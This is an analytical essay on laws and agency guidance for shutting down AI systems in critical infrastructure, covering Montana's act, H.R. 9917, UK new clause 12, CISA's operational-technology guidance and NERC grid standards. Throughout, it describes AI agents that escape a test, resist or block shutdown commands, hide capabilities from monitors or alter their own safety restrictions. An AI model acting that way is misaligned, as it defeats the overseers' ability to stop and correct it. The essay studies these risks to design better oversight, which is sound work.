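The Montana Legislature then struck out all three duties. The amended bill required only that the organisation write a risk management policy after deploying the AI. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The codified text, section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), contains nothing on override or fallback.

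A Montana waterworks can therefore install and run an AI chlorine controller before writing the policy, and the act sets no deadline for writing it. The waterworks might decide in its policy that staff should practise dosing by hand, but the act does not require them to.

The amendments also narrowed the section to "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. As MultiState points out, the act does not define a consequential decision, so it is unclear whether setting a chlorine dose counts. The Montana Legislature excluded cybersecurity software, and also tools that give information or recommendations in natural language if they are subject to a policy against unlawful content. A language model used to advise a dispatcher on which breakers to open would probably fall outside the section, however much the dispatcher relied on it.

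A less conspicuous change, to the bill's list of compelling government interests, may matter more. One example in the introduced bill was ensuring that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The enacted version reduced that example to ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. A city or state agency that wanted to require drills with AI switched off could have cited the original example in its defence. It could still argue that drills serve a compelling interest, because the list is not exhaustive, or that they do not restrict computing at all. But if a court found that drills did restrict computing, the agency would have to meet a standard that MultiState calls very difficult to satisfy. The act may therefore have made it harder for other Montana authorities to require a human override, which it was originally meant to mandate.

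The versions of the bill do not show who asked for the change or why. Zolnikov sponsored the bill throughout, and he told Pluribus News that most states were going in the wrong direction "because of fear-mongering". That explains why the bill included a right to compute, but not why he first included a shutdown duty or why it was later removed. The clause accepting federal plans suggests that duplicate paperwork was one concern.

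Arizona enacted a narrower law, HB 2342, in the same month. It stops local governments from restricting computing at people's homes, so an infrastructure duty would not obviously fit in it. New Hampshire lawmakers proposed a right to compute as a constitutional amendment, CACR 6, which had made less progress when MultiState compared the three.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The text that Lieu released places the bill's duties on AI companies, whereas Montana's original bill placed them on infrastructure owners.

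A company is covered if it operates an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, offers that system to others, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The secretary would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment, acting through the director of CISA. The secretary could also order a company to take any of these steps after determining that one of the following had occurred outside structured testing:

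- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- The AI did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

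Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the secretary could act under the others before anyone is harmed. The fourth is broad enough to cover an agent that changes one of its own safety restrictions without permission, although the response must be proportionate.

Colgan and colleagues expect that under current US law, officials would have to go to court before cutting a data centre's power. Under the bill, the company would have to comply first and could challenge the order afterwards. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

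The bill speeds up an order to an AI company, but does little for the other systems and people that a shutdown depends on. It doesn't mention electricity supply, backup generators, emergency communications or trained staff, and it doesn't require drills or a shutdown mechanism that is independent of the AI. A company could comply by using an AI agent to shut down other agents, if the secretary's rules allowed it. The rules might fill these gaps, but the bill doesn't require the secretary to fill them.

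The order may also go to the wrong company. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario probably earns too little to be covered. The model's original developer may be covered but cannot switch off the tuned copy. Officials would need another way to reach the firm or the owner of the hardware it rents.

The bill gives customers limited protection. In writing the rules, the secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The secretary must also consider, but need not impose, a safe-fallback requirement that companies be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. After an order, the company must tell users about it as far as practicable, but the bill sets no minimum notice period. A waterworks that relied on the model might learn of the order only when its controller stopped, and the bill does not require the waterworks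 to prepare for that.

The penalties are up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum revenue for coverage would owe a year's revenue in 25 days. But the bill does not treat a technical defect as a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. On a literal reading, a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could repair it four weeks later and owe nothing. Lawmakers could close this gap by limiting the exception to defects that companies find and report before an emergency order.

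The exclusion of testing creates a more immediate problem, because the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such an incident. The bill defines red-teaming, the best-known kind of structured testing, as happening in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents left that environment. Even then, the bill probably doesn't cover models that a company hasn't offered to anyone. This is a serious omission because developers' most capable models are often unreleased.

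The bill had twelve cosponsors by 19 October 2026, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January, after which supporters would have to reintroduce the bill. In September, senators announced a bill with an "emergency button", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

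A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its cosponsor Lori Trahan has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Even the original bill would probably let a state revive Montana's first draft, because that draft regulated the organisations that use AI in infrastructure, not AI developers.

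### The UK's last-resort powers

The MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons on 2 June 2026 that there was "no big red button" for a data centre that endangers people or infrastructure (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His remedy was new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, under which regulations could empower the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system that it runs (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026).

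The clause covers more of the control path than the American bill. The regulations would have to set requirements for data-centre operators on four matters:

- the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown
- secure channels through which the minister can send the order
- regular exercises in receiving the order and carrying it out
- an incident report and preventive measures before the site restarts

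"Equipment" could include a circuit that stops the backup generators, although the clause doesn't mention electricity. Breaching the requirements would be an offence. If officials reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or was about to, regulations could let them close the premises or turn the systems off themselves. This would cover operators who refuse to act or cannot be reached, whereas the American bill relies on the company to act. Operators could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation.

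The clause does not require the minister to consider how a shutdown would affect hospitals or utilities that use the data centre. It also does not require that their services keep running or that the shutdown equipment work without AI.

The power is also narrower than its supporters suggest. Sobel said that it could be used when there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". Computer Weekly reported that Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, said it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But the clause defines an emergency as an existing compromise of a network or information system that poses a catastrophic risk. An AI system must have contributed to the compromise and must already be available to many people in the UK or to essential services. A dangerous model still in training would not normally qualify, so the minister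 could not use the stop equipment that the clause would require its data centre to install.

The table compares the four texts.

| | Montana bill as introduced | Montana law as enacted | H.R. 9917 | UK new clause 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Users of AI that controls critical infrastructure | The same, for "critical" AI only | The largest AI providers | Data-centre operators |
| Ability to stop the AI | Required | Not required | Required | Required through regulations |
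| Ability to operate without it | Required | Not required | The secretary must consider backup systems | Not mentioned |
| Practice | A tested fallback policy | Not required | Not required | Regular exercises |
| Means of sending the order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Secure channels |
| AI kept out of the stop mechanism | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

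Eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored the clause. When they published it, the government had not endorsed it. The Commons debated it on 16 June 2026, and the bill then moved to the House of Lords.

The UK government proposed its own power, "vendor-related directions", in amendments published in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). A minister could order an operator of essential services to remove, disable or modify a supplier's product if its use could put national security at risk. The amendments do not single out AI, but a minister could presumably use them to take a vendor's AI out of a substation, even before any incident. This would exclude AI one product at a time. The power suits a slow withdrawal better than an emergency, because Parliament would first have to approve regulations covering the operator, with a separate procedure for urgent cases,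 and the direction would have to allow a reasonable time for compliance.

### Whether a shutdown control is worth its risks

Supporters argue that people cannot improvise a shutdown during a crisis. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law guarantees that companies can stop their most powerful models. Lieu's office adds that the Commerce Department had to rely awkwardly on an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. Officials therefore already have some power to act, though Congress designed it for a different purpose. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network also makes a commercial case, comparing shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. Customers may trust a system more if they can stop it, but a company that could profit from a shutdown control would have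 less need for a law requiring one.

The argument for preparing in advance is sound, because nobody can fit a stop circuit to a generator or train a night shift in the half hour after an agent escapes. But it supports testing and fallbacks at least as much as legal authority, and H.R. 9917 provides far more on authority than on the other two.

Opponents reply that the control would itself be a target. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the debate on new clause 12, in which MPs described similar risks. The chair of Parliament's national security committee warned that hundreds of buses in Norway and Denmark had arrived from China with kill switches that could have been used to disable whole transport networks. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, feared hostile use of such switches through the radio modules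 that connect equipment to mobile networks. A control that lets a minister stop British data centres could do similar damage if an enemy gained control of it.

The calculation used earlier for shutdown decisions can be extended to show how much this matters. Suppose that real emergencies occur *e* times a year and that hostile or mistaken shutdowns occur *m* times a year. With the cost *C*, the loss *L* and the chance of success *q* as before, and leaving aside the cost of building it, the control is worth having when

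*e* × (*q* × *L* − *C*) > *m* × *C*

If a real emergency came once a century, then on the earlier invented figures (a $100 billion loss, a 50% chance of success and $20 billion of disruption) the control would save an average of $300 million a year. One wrongful shutdown every 67 years would cancel that benefit. If tested fallbacks cut the disruption to $4 billion, the control would still be worthwhile unless wrongful shutdowns came more often than about once every nine years. A shutdown law without a fallback duty is therefore much more exposed to this objection. The figures also overstate the control's value, because an attacker could time a wrongful shutdown for the worst moment, such as a cold evening when the grid has little power to spare.

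The seriousness of the threat depends on how the control works. Under H.R. 9917, an official sends an order and the company's staff carry it out. The government has no remote switch, so an intruder would have to forge a convincing order or break into the company's own controls. The secure channels in new clause 12 would make forgery harder. A manual switch at the site would be harder to attack from a distance, and with separate switches for each site, an intruder could not use one stolen password to shut them all down. Separate switches would also help protect the grid from a sudden loss of demand like the one PJM faced in July 2026.

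Each of these protections slows a real shutdown. Waiting for two signatures and a drive to the substation may be acceptable when an AI system is misbehaving at one site, but not when an agent is copying itself elsewhere.

The trade-off is sharper for controls built into hardware. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. A rogue agent couldn't keep such a chip running by blocking the authorisation, because the chip would stop without it. But anyone who could block the authorisations could stop every chip that depended on them, including those serving hospitals.

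The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* states the most extreme form of the objection in its title. It opens with a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers, then dismisses such scenarios as science fiction. If one did occur, a switch that needed those passwords would be useless. That is a good reason to keep the switch separate from the AI, but it doesn't show that having no switch would be safer.

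Even when a switch works as intended, shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it, IT Brew notes. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today", because businesses use so many models and agents. He recommends that each organisation control its own switch. His point is a reason not to promise that one order could stop all AI, though neither H.R. 9917 nor new clause 12 does so. It also supports a duty on each infrastructure owner, like Montana's original one.

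Some critics accept a kill switch but dispute who should control it. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy would leave it with the companies. That would avoid political misuse, but it fails when a company cannot or will not act, which is the situation emergency powers are meant for. The same report quotes Bill Gates calling a kill switch "not enough" and urging continuous automated monitoring. Monitoring would help people decide when to use a switch, but it would also put more AI into the control path.

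The complaint that these rules burden lawful computing is weak against H.R. 9917, because its revenue threshold exempts all but the largest providers. It was more reasonable against Montana's first draft. Montana law lists 22 categories of critical infrastructure facility, according to MultiState, and the duty to test a fallback applied regardless of size, so a small-town waterworks would have had the same obligations as a large power company. Legislators could have set a size threshold or given small operators more time, while keeping the duty for the rest.

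## Government guidance that lets AI advise but not decide

Under all of these bills, a utility would still have to decide which jobs to give to AI. The fullest advice from cybersecurity agencies on that question is the guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published with seven other agencies on 3 December 2025. The agencies say a model may study a plant's data and recommend actions, but people or conventional automation should keep control, and the plant should keep working if the model fails.

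The best argument for letting AI advise but not decide is that nobody has to prove the model is good. Engineers have no accepted way to verify a large neural network for a safety function, but they can check that a cable carries data in only one direction. An owner can use forecasts from a model that nobody fully understands, because other equipment limits what the model can do. Most of the remaining risk comes from the people who read the forecasts, since those limits don't apply to them.

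### The recommendations and the reasons for them

CISA gives its strongest warning about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they are not reliable enough. A language model can invent a plausible reading, and an operator who believes it may run equipment outside its safe limits. The advice covers only physical (functional) safety, so it might not apply to a decision to disconnect a data centre because of a rogue agent. It also doesn't clearly rule out a small model trained for one task, although CISA warns that AI in general may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions on its own.

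CISA also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision, because problems can escalate before operators notice them and AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. Nobody can approve every action of a controller that adjusts a generator several times a second, so in practice the advice suits slower decisions, such as an hourly schedule, and leaves fast ones to conventional automation. Where AI changes control logic, CISA suggests using thresholds or second sensors to bring in a person. For example, a waterworks might let its controller vary the chlorine dose by up to a fifth and require approval for larger changes.

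CISA also prefers push-based designs, in which a computer inside the control network sends selected readings out, so the AI needs no standing access. If an AI server logs in to collect the readings instead, an intruder who takes over the server can use that login to enter the control network. An ordinary network connection carries replies even when the plant's side opens it, so CISA recommends one-way transfer for data going to business networks. The strictest form is a data diode, which has an optical transmitter on the plant's side, a receiver on the other and no return path.

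Any process that uses AI should also be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should set thresholds for doing so. The threshold depends on how long the fallback takes to work:

Latest safe threshold = limit − (rate of change × time to take over)

Suppose the waterworks' separate trip acts at 3 grams of chlorine per cubic metre, and a faulty AI controller raises the level by 0.1 grams a minute. If a conventional controller needs five minutes to correct the dose, it must take over by 2.5 grams. If staff need 15 minutes to correct it by hand, they must start by 1.5 grams. This threshold is much closer to the normal level of 1 gram, so harmless fluctuations will trigger the fallback more often.

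Performance thresholds won't help if officials want to switch off an AI system that appears to be working well, or if a rogue agent keeps its outputs normal while it prepares something else. Staff also need a shutdown command that works at any time. CISA adds that operators can move from fixed software safety thresholds to anomaly detection as they gain experience. If the detector were a learned model, one model would determine when people should stop relying on another, so owners would do well to keep a fixed limit as a backup.

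Contracts with vendors should let the operator turn AI features on and off, because an owner cannot go back to running without the AI if only the vendor can disable it. CISA also advises owners to list their AI components and whatever relies on them. It further advises logging AI actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, which would let investigators of an unexplained breaker operation tell whether AI had sent the command.

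### A maintenance predictor with and without write access

CISA works through a fictional case in which an organisation considers using AI to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, aiming to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Suppose a utility installs such a predictor at a 100 MW hydro station that the grid needs for black start. Vibration and temperature readings leave through a data diode, the model runs on a server elsewhere, and staff read its advice on a separate screen.

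In the alternative design, the same model can write setpoints, the target values that the generator's controller follows. When the model predicts bearing damage, it can reduce the output to 60 MW.

| What goes wrong | One-way link, advice only | Same model with write access |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts a fault that isn't there | Staff may stop a healthy generator or replace a good part | Output drops by 40 MW before anyone checks |
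| The model misses a worn bearing | The generator may fail without warning | The generator may fail without warning |
| An intruder takes over the server | The intruder can falsify advice but cannot send commands through the link | The intruder can change the generator's output |
| The server loses power | Advice stops and the generator keeps running | The controller needs a rule for what to do without new setpoints |
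| Staff stop the generator in an emergency | The model cannot countermand them through the link | The model may send a new setpoint, which the controller has to reject |

The one-way link prevents the model from sending commands, whether the cause is an error, an intrusion or resistance to a shutdown. A cheaper compromise would let the model write setpoints, but the controller would accept only values between 90 and 100 MW, and none after a stop. A bad setpoint could then remove at most 10 MW, but the protection would depend on the controller's software and on everyone who can change it.

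Neither design prevents bad advice. CISA tells owners to find out how many false alarms to expect for each true one, and false alarms can outnumber true ones. Suppose the utility has 50 generators and ten failures a year, and the model warns of nine of them. Checking every generator weekly makes 2,600 checks a year. If 1% of these produce a false alarm, staff get 26 false alarms and nine real ones, so only about one alarm in four is right. Acting on every alarm would mean a lot of needless work, but staff who learn to ignore alarms will miss real faults. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about three alarms in four would be right.

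An intelligent opponent could also exploit the advice, even if the data diode worked perfectly. An intruder who controlled the predictor could falsely report bearing damage at two black-start stations in the same week. Staff might sensibly take both out of service, and the grid would lose the generators it needs to restart.

CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. This works well for a bearing, which a technician can inspect before anyone stops the machine for repair. It works less well when a model predicts that disconnecting a data centre will collapse the voltage, because the dispatcher may have no second forecast and little time. Limiting AI to advice therefore gives more protection in routine maintenance than in an emergency shutdown.

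The one-way link has other limits. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more precise attacks, and a diode doesn't protect the data once it has left the plant. CISA also says operators should ideally be able to track the AI's performance on their existing screens. Those screens are usually inside the control network, so the information would need a way back in. A separate screen keeps the link one-way but gives operators one more display to watch.

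### Voluntary advice with vendor contributions

CISA states that the guidance is voluntary, imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal obligations. A utility that gave an AI agent full control of its breakers would therefore not breach any requirement in the guidance, though it might break some other rule. Two partner agencies announced the guidance in different tones, but neither announcement makes it binding. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's notice, *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence*, urges owners to implement the principles. NSA (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency, encourages them to use AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, and to push data to a separate AI system "where appropriate".

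Compliance with the advice is also hard to measure. CISA's guidance does not say how quickly a plant must revert to manual control or how long it must then run that way, whereas CI Fortify at least gives a period for isolation. CISA's guidance acknowledges that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. It also leaves open whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for OT. These gaps would make firm tests difficult to write, but an agency could still ask owners to show that their fallback works.

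CISA credits contributions to the guidance from BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, and from Australian infrastructure organisations. Most of the named companies sell security or network products, so they could profit if owners adopt AI and then buy tools to monitor it. They also know the equipment, and CISA does not record what each of them contributed. The guidance doesn't read like a sales document, since CISA tells owners to consider whether an established tool would meet their needs before they choose AI.

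### Later guidance on agents

The agencies gave stricter advice about AI agents five months later. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and four other agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Announcing the document on 1 May, CISA (2026) repeated the advice not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would keep agents away from breakers and chlorine pumps. But the document is about IT environments, and it refers readers to the December 2025 guidance on governing AI in OT.

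Several of its recommendations would still be useful in a control room. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent should be unable to change its own permissions or write to the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent meant to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent meant to keep a generator running could block a shutdown command for the same reason.

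The agencies also recommend that AI agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That is a good default for office work, but an agent that controlled a pump would need a fallback before it stopped. The agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and require a person's approval only when the stakes are high. They would also let an organisation increase an agent's independence in stages. A utility could therefore start with an agent that only advises and later let it act while still following the guidance, if it classed the actions as having moderate stakes.

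Agents that defend networks might also block a legitimate command to open breakers. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action, and that the safest actions to automate are often those that advise a person. An agent limited to advice could warn the dispatcher about the command but could not stop it. Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, said more research was needed on how to prove that actions thought to be low-risk really are.

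In October 2026, NIST, CISA and NSA listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). NSA has also published advice on "zero trust" in OT, an approach that assumes intruders may already be inside and keeps verifying every user, device and communication. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports NSA's warning that AI in OT brings new risks and points of attack. The article still cites the December 2025 document as the joint guidance on using AI in OT.

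No agency appears to have issued guidance specifically on agents in OT, so a utility that wants an agent in its control room has to combine the documents. A cautious reading would let the agent draft a switching plan, which a dispatcher would check and then enter through a system the agent cannot reach.

### The 2024 US guidelines and China's framework

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already issued guidelines on AI for infrastructure owners in April 2024. They applied NIST's risk framework and were issued under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted DHS's Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*. ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists four steps for owners: build an organisation that takes AI risk seriously (govern), study how it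 uses AI (map), track the risks (measure) and act on the most important ones (manage). An owner could follow all four and still have to decide whether a model may write setpoints. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and it is unclear whether DHS still supports the guidelines. The 2025 document is now the more useful guide for OT.

China's approach, like the American one, keeps the final decision with people, but it puts more emphasis on an emergency stop. The Chinese standards committee TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which has five levels of risk, on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that the framework covers the misuse of critical infrastructure. *How China Views AI Risks and What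 to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes its principle that people should keep "the final decision-making authority" through a control system at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control".

A one-click stop would halt a rogue agent faster than CISA's threshold-based fallback. But, like the EU's stop button, it would not determine what controls a waterworks' chlorine after the stop. CISA pays more attention to what happens after a stop and less to how an official outside the plant could order one.

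The Chinese framework isn't binding either, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States. Standards on labelling AI-generated content, which grew out of the framework's first version, took effect within about a year. The new version also calls on sector regulators to adapt its risk grades. If China's electricity regulator did so and added the principle of human control, Chinese grid operators could have a legal duty to follow that principle, whereas CISA leaves the matter to each owner.

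## The case that existing grid standards are enough

North American grid companies already work under binding reliability standards. There are more than 100 of these, and over 1,800 registered organisations keep evidence that they comply, according to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, submitted to the US Department of Energy in April 2024. None of the standards appears to address machine learning by name. On one view, this is right, because regulators should govern what a tool can do to the grid and leave its owner to decide how the software works. For example, a load forecast that is 1,000 MW too low causes the same shortage whether it came from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

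The blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada helps explain the appeal of this approach. An ordinary software bug stopped the alarms at an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't know for more than an hour. NERC's standard TOP-010 now requires a monitor that warns operators when their alarm processor fails. The standard applies to a machine-learned alarm filter as well as to older software, without any amendment. But it would not help if the filter kept running and hid an alarm the operators needed.

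A technology-neutral rule also doesn't need to define AI, so a vendor cannot escape it by calling a neural network "advanced analytics". But this works only if every tool that matters falls under some requirement, and that requirement covers how the tool is likely to fail.

### The 15-minute test

NERC's cybersecurity rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. Under CIP-002, the owner first identifies the devices whose loss or misuse would quickly affect the grid. Under the definition printed in the Federal Register (2013), a device qualifies if making it unavailable, degrading it or misusing it would do harm "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation". The definition disregards redundancy, so the owner may not exclude a device on the grounds that other equipment would take over.

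The time limit separates equipment for running the grid from tools for planning it, regardless of the type of software. A neural network and a 1990s controller both count as equipment for running it if they can trip a large generator.

The owner then groups the qualifying devices into systems and rates each system's impact as high, medium or low. The largest control centres rate high. A power plant of at least 1,500 MW or a 500 kV substation typically rates medium, and most other sites rate low. NERC's *CIP-002-8*, which the federal regulator FERC approved in March 2026, keeps the principle that protection should match the harm that loss, compromise or misuse could cause.

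These ratings depend heavily on size, which can understate a site's value in an emergency. CIP-002 puts black-start units in the low category, so a 100 MW hydro station that a region needs for its restart may get lighter protection than a large coal plant that needs the station's power to start. Sites are also rated one at a time. If a vendor put the same model into the local controllers of twenty 100 MW stations, one flaw could affect 2,000 MW, but each station would still rate low. FERC (2026) has approved new baseline controls for low-impact systems because of the risk of coordinated attacks on them. Those controls make it harder for an intruder to reach all twenty stations, but they would not correct a flaw the vendor had already installed.

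Grid standards don't cover many of the controls needed for an emergency shutdown. US law excludes local distribution from the bulk power system, so the breaker that feeds a small data centre may not count. The definition also leaves out waterworks and their chlorine controllers. Those sites would need their own rules even if the grid standards were complete.

### What the standards require

For systems rated medium or high, CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter, a network boundary that traffic may cross only at controlled points and for a stated reason. People who log in from outside generally must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than one way. The utility must also be able to cut off a vendor's remote session.

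CIP-010 requires the utility to record which software each system runs, authorise changes to it and check that they have not weakened the system's security. CIP-013 requires a plan for supply-chain risk, including how vendors will report security incidents and how the utility can verify that software is genuine. The utility has fewer duties for low-impact systems.

Another standard, EOP-008, requires operators to prepare for losing a control centre. They must be able to switch to backup facilities within two hours and must test this every year, running on the backup for at least two hours. The main and backup facilities must not depend on each other. EOP-008 is stronger on recovery than anything in CISA's guidance on AI, because it sets a time limit and requires a test. But the main and backup facilities may still rely on the same vendor's model, and the test will not reveal this if the model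 works normally that day.

NERC also requires people in the control room. Under PER-003, utilities must staff certain real-time positions with operators who hold a NERC certificate, which an AI agent cannot obtain. A utility therefore could not leave its control room entirely to an agent. It could still have a certified operator approve whatever the agent proposed, because no standard sets how much of the analysis the operator must do. TOP-001 requires the transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable, and others must generally follow its instructions. But this authority exists to protect the grid, which leaves open whether a dispatcher may disconnect a data centre to stop a rogue AI system.

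The training standard, PER-005, has a similar weakness. Each utility lists the real-time tasks its operators perform to keep the grid reliable, trains them for those tasks and verifies that they can do them. If an AI tool took over planning voltage adjustments, the utility might remove that task from the list, and its staff would no longer need to show that they could do it by hand. A utility could prevent this by keeping the manual version on the list.

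### A forecaster, an adviser and a controller

The table shows how the standards would apply to three machine-learning tools.

| Tool | Does it meet the 15-minute test? | What binds the utility | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster in the cloud | Usually not | Duties to plan for the next day's demand and to keep the grid in balance | Slow damage from a biased forecast |
| Adviser in the control room | Depends on how operators use it | Rules on certified operators and real-time assessments; many CIP requirements if the tool runs inside the perimeter | Bad advice on a separate screen |
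| Controller that opens breakers | Yes, if the breakers belong to the bulk grid | CIP requirements according to the impact rating; possibly a design review | Whether its decisions are good, and whether retraining has changed them |

Suppose the forecaster predicts a peak of 19,000 MW for tomorrow evening, but demand will actually reach 20,000 MW. The CIP requirements don't apply to the forecaster because its error does no harm within 15 minutes. By mid-morning the dispatcher can see that demand is running above the forecast and can start more power stations. If too few are available, the utility must still keep the grid in balance, and a software error doesn't excuse it from that duty. The technology-neutral approach works well here because the dispatcher and the balancing rules can help prevent a bad forecast from causing a blackout.

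The 15-minute test works less well if the utility connects the forecaster more directly. A model that feeds a new figure into automatic dispatch every five minutes can influence three rounds of dispatch in that time and should qualify, but the owner has to notice that the tool's role has changed and reclassify it. An intruder could also bias the forecasts a little each day until the utility keeps too few generators in reserve, and each forecast would still pass the test.

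The adviser is the hardest of the three to classify. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes decision-support systems that would give operators real-time recommendations so they can decide faster at critical moments. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, a report from a US national laboratory, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose an adviser called eGridGPT, which would use generative AI and a simulated copy of the grid. They call for rigorous testing and human oversight, and list validating and certifying models among the remaining problems.

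If such an adviser runs on a computer inside the electronic perimeter, many CIP requirements apply even if it fails the 15-minute test, because an intruder could use the computer to reach other equipment there. In September 2025 FERC also told NERC to extend the supply-chain standards to certain network-connected equipment, which should include computers of this kind. These rules already influence design. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the same laboratory under its new name, says of the CIP standards, "Currently, no cloud service allowed". That is too broad for a day-ahead forecaster outside the perimeter, but it explains why the laboratory's researchers want to run control-room models on the utility's own computers.

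Suppose a utility follows CISA's advice and sends grid data through a one-way link to an AI adviser on a separate network. The utility can then more easily argue that the adviser falls outside the CIP standards, because it cannot send anything to the controls. But a false warning of voltage collapse from the adviser could still lead the dispatcher to delay disconnecting a data centre, even though no grid equipment had malfunctioned and nobody had broken into any system.

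Defenders' first answer is that the definition covers any tool whose misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes, even if the harm occurs because a person acted on the tool's advice. This is a fair reading, and NERC has long treated operators' awareness of the grid as a function to protect in its guidance on CIP-002. But the owner classifies the tool first, and an owner who wants to avoid the requirements can point out that the operator was free to ignore the advice. The reading also helps little in the data-centre case, where the delay may harm people without harming the grid.

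The second answer is that other rules already give operators independent information. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, transmission operators and reliability coordinators must run a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, using tools that calculate what would happen if a line or generator failed. A dispatcher who doubts the AI adviser can compare its prediction with the latest assessment. But this comparison is useful only if the assessment is separate from the adviser, and a utility could also use an AI tool to run the assessment, as long as it finishes in time.

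The controller is the clearest case for the technology-neutral view, because a device that can open transmission breakers plainly meets the 15-minute test. At a medium-impact substation, the utility would have to place the controller inside a security perimeter, control who can change it and plan for supply-chain risks when buying it. An intruder would face the same obstacles whether the controller used a neural network or a fixed rule.

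Those obstacles protect the controller from outsiders. They do much less if the danger comes from the controller's own model, because the utility has already authorised the controller to send commands to the breakers. A harmful command looks the same on the network as a useful one. The standards also do not require that the dispatcher be able to open a breaker and prevent the controller from closing it again.

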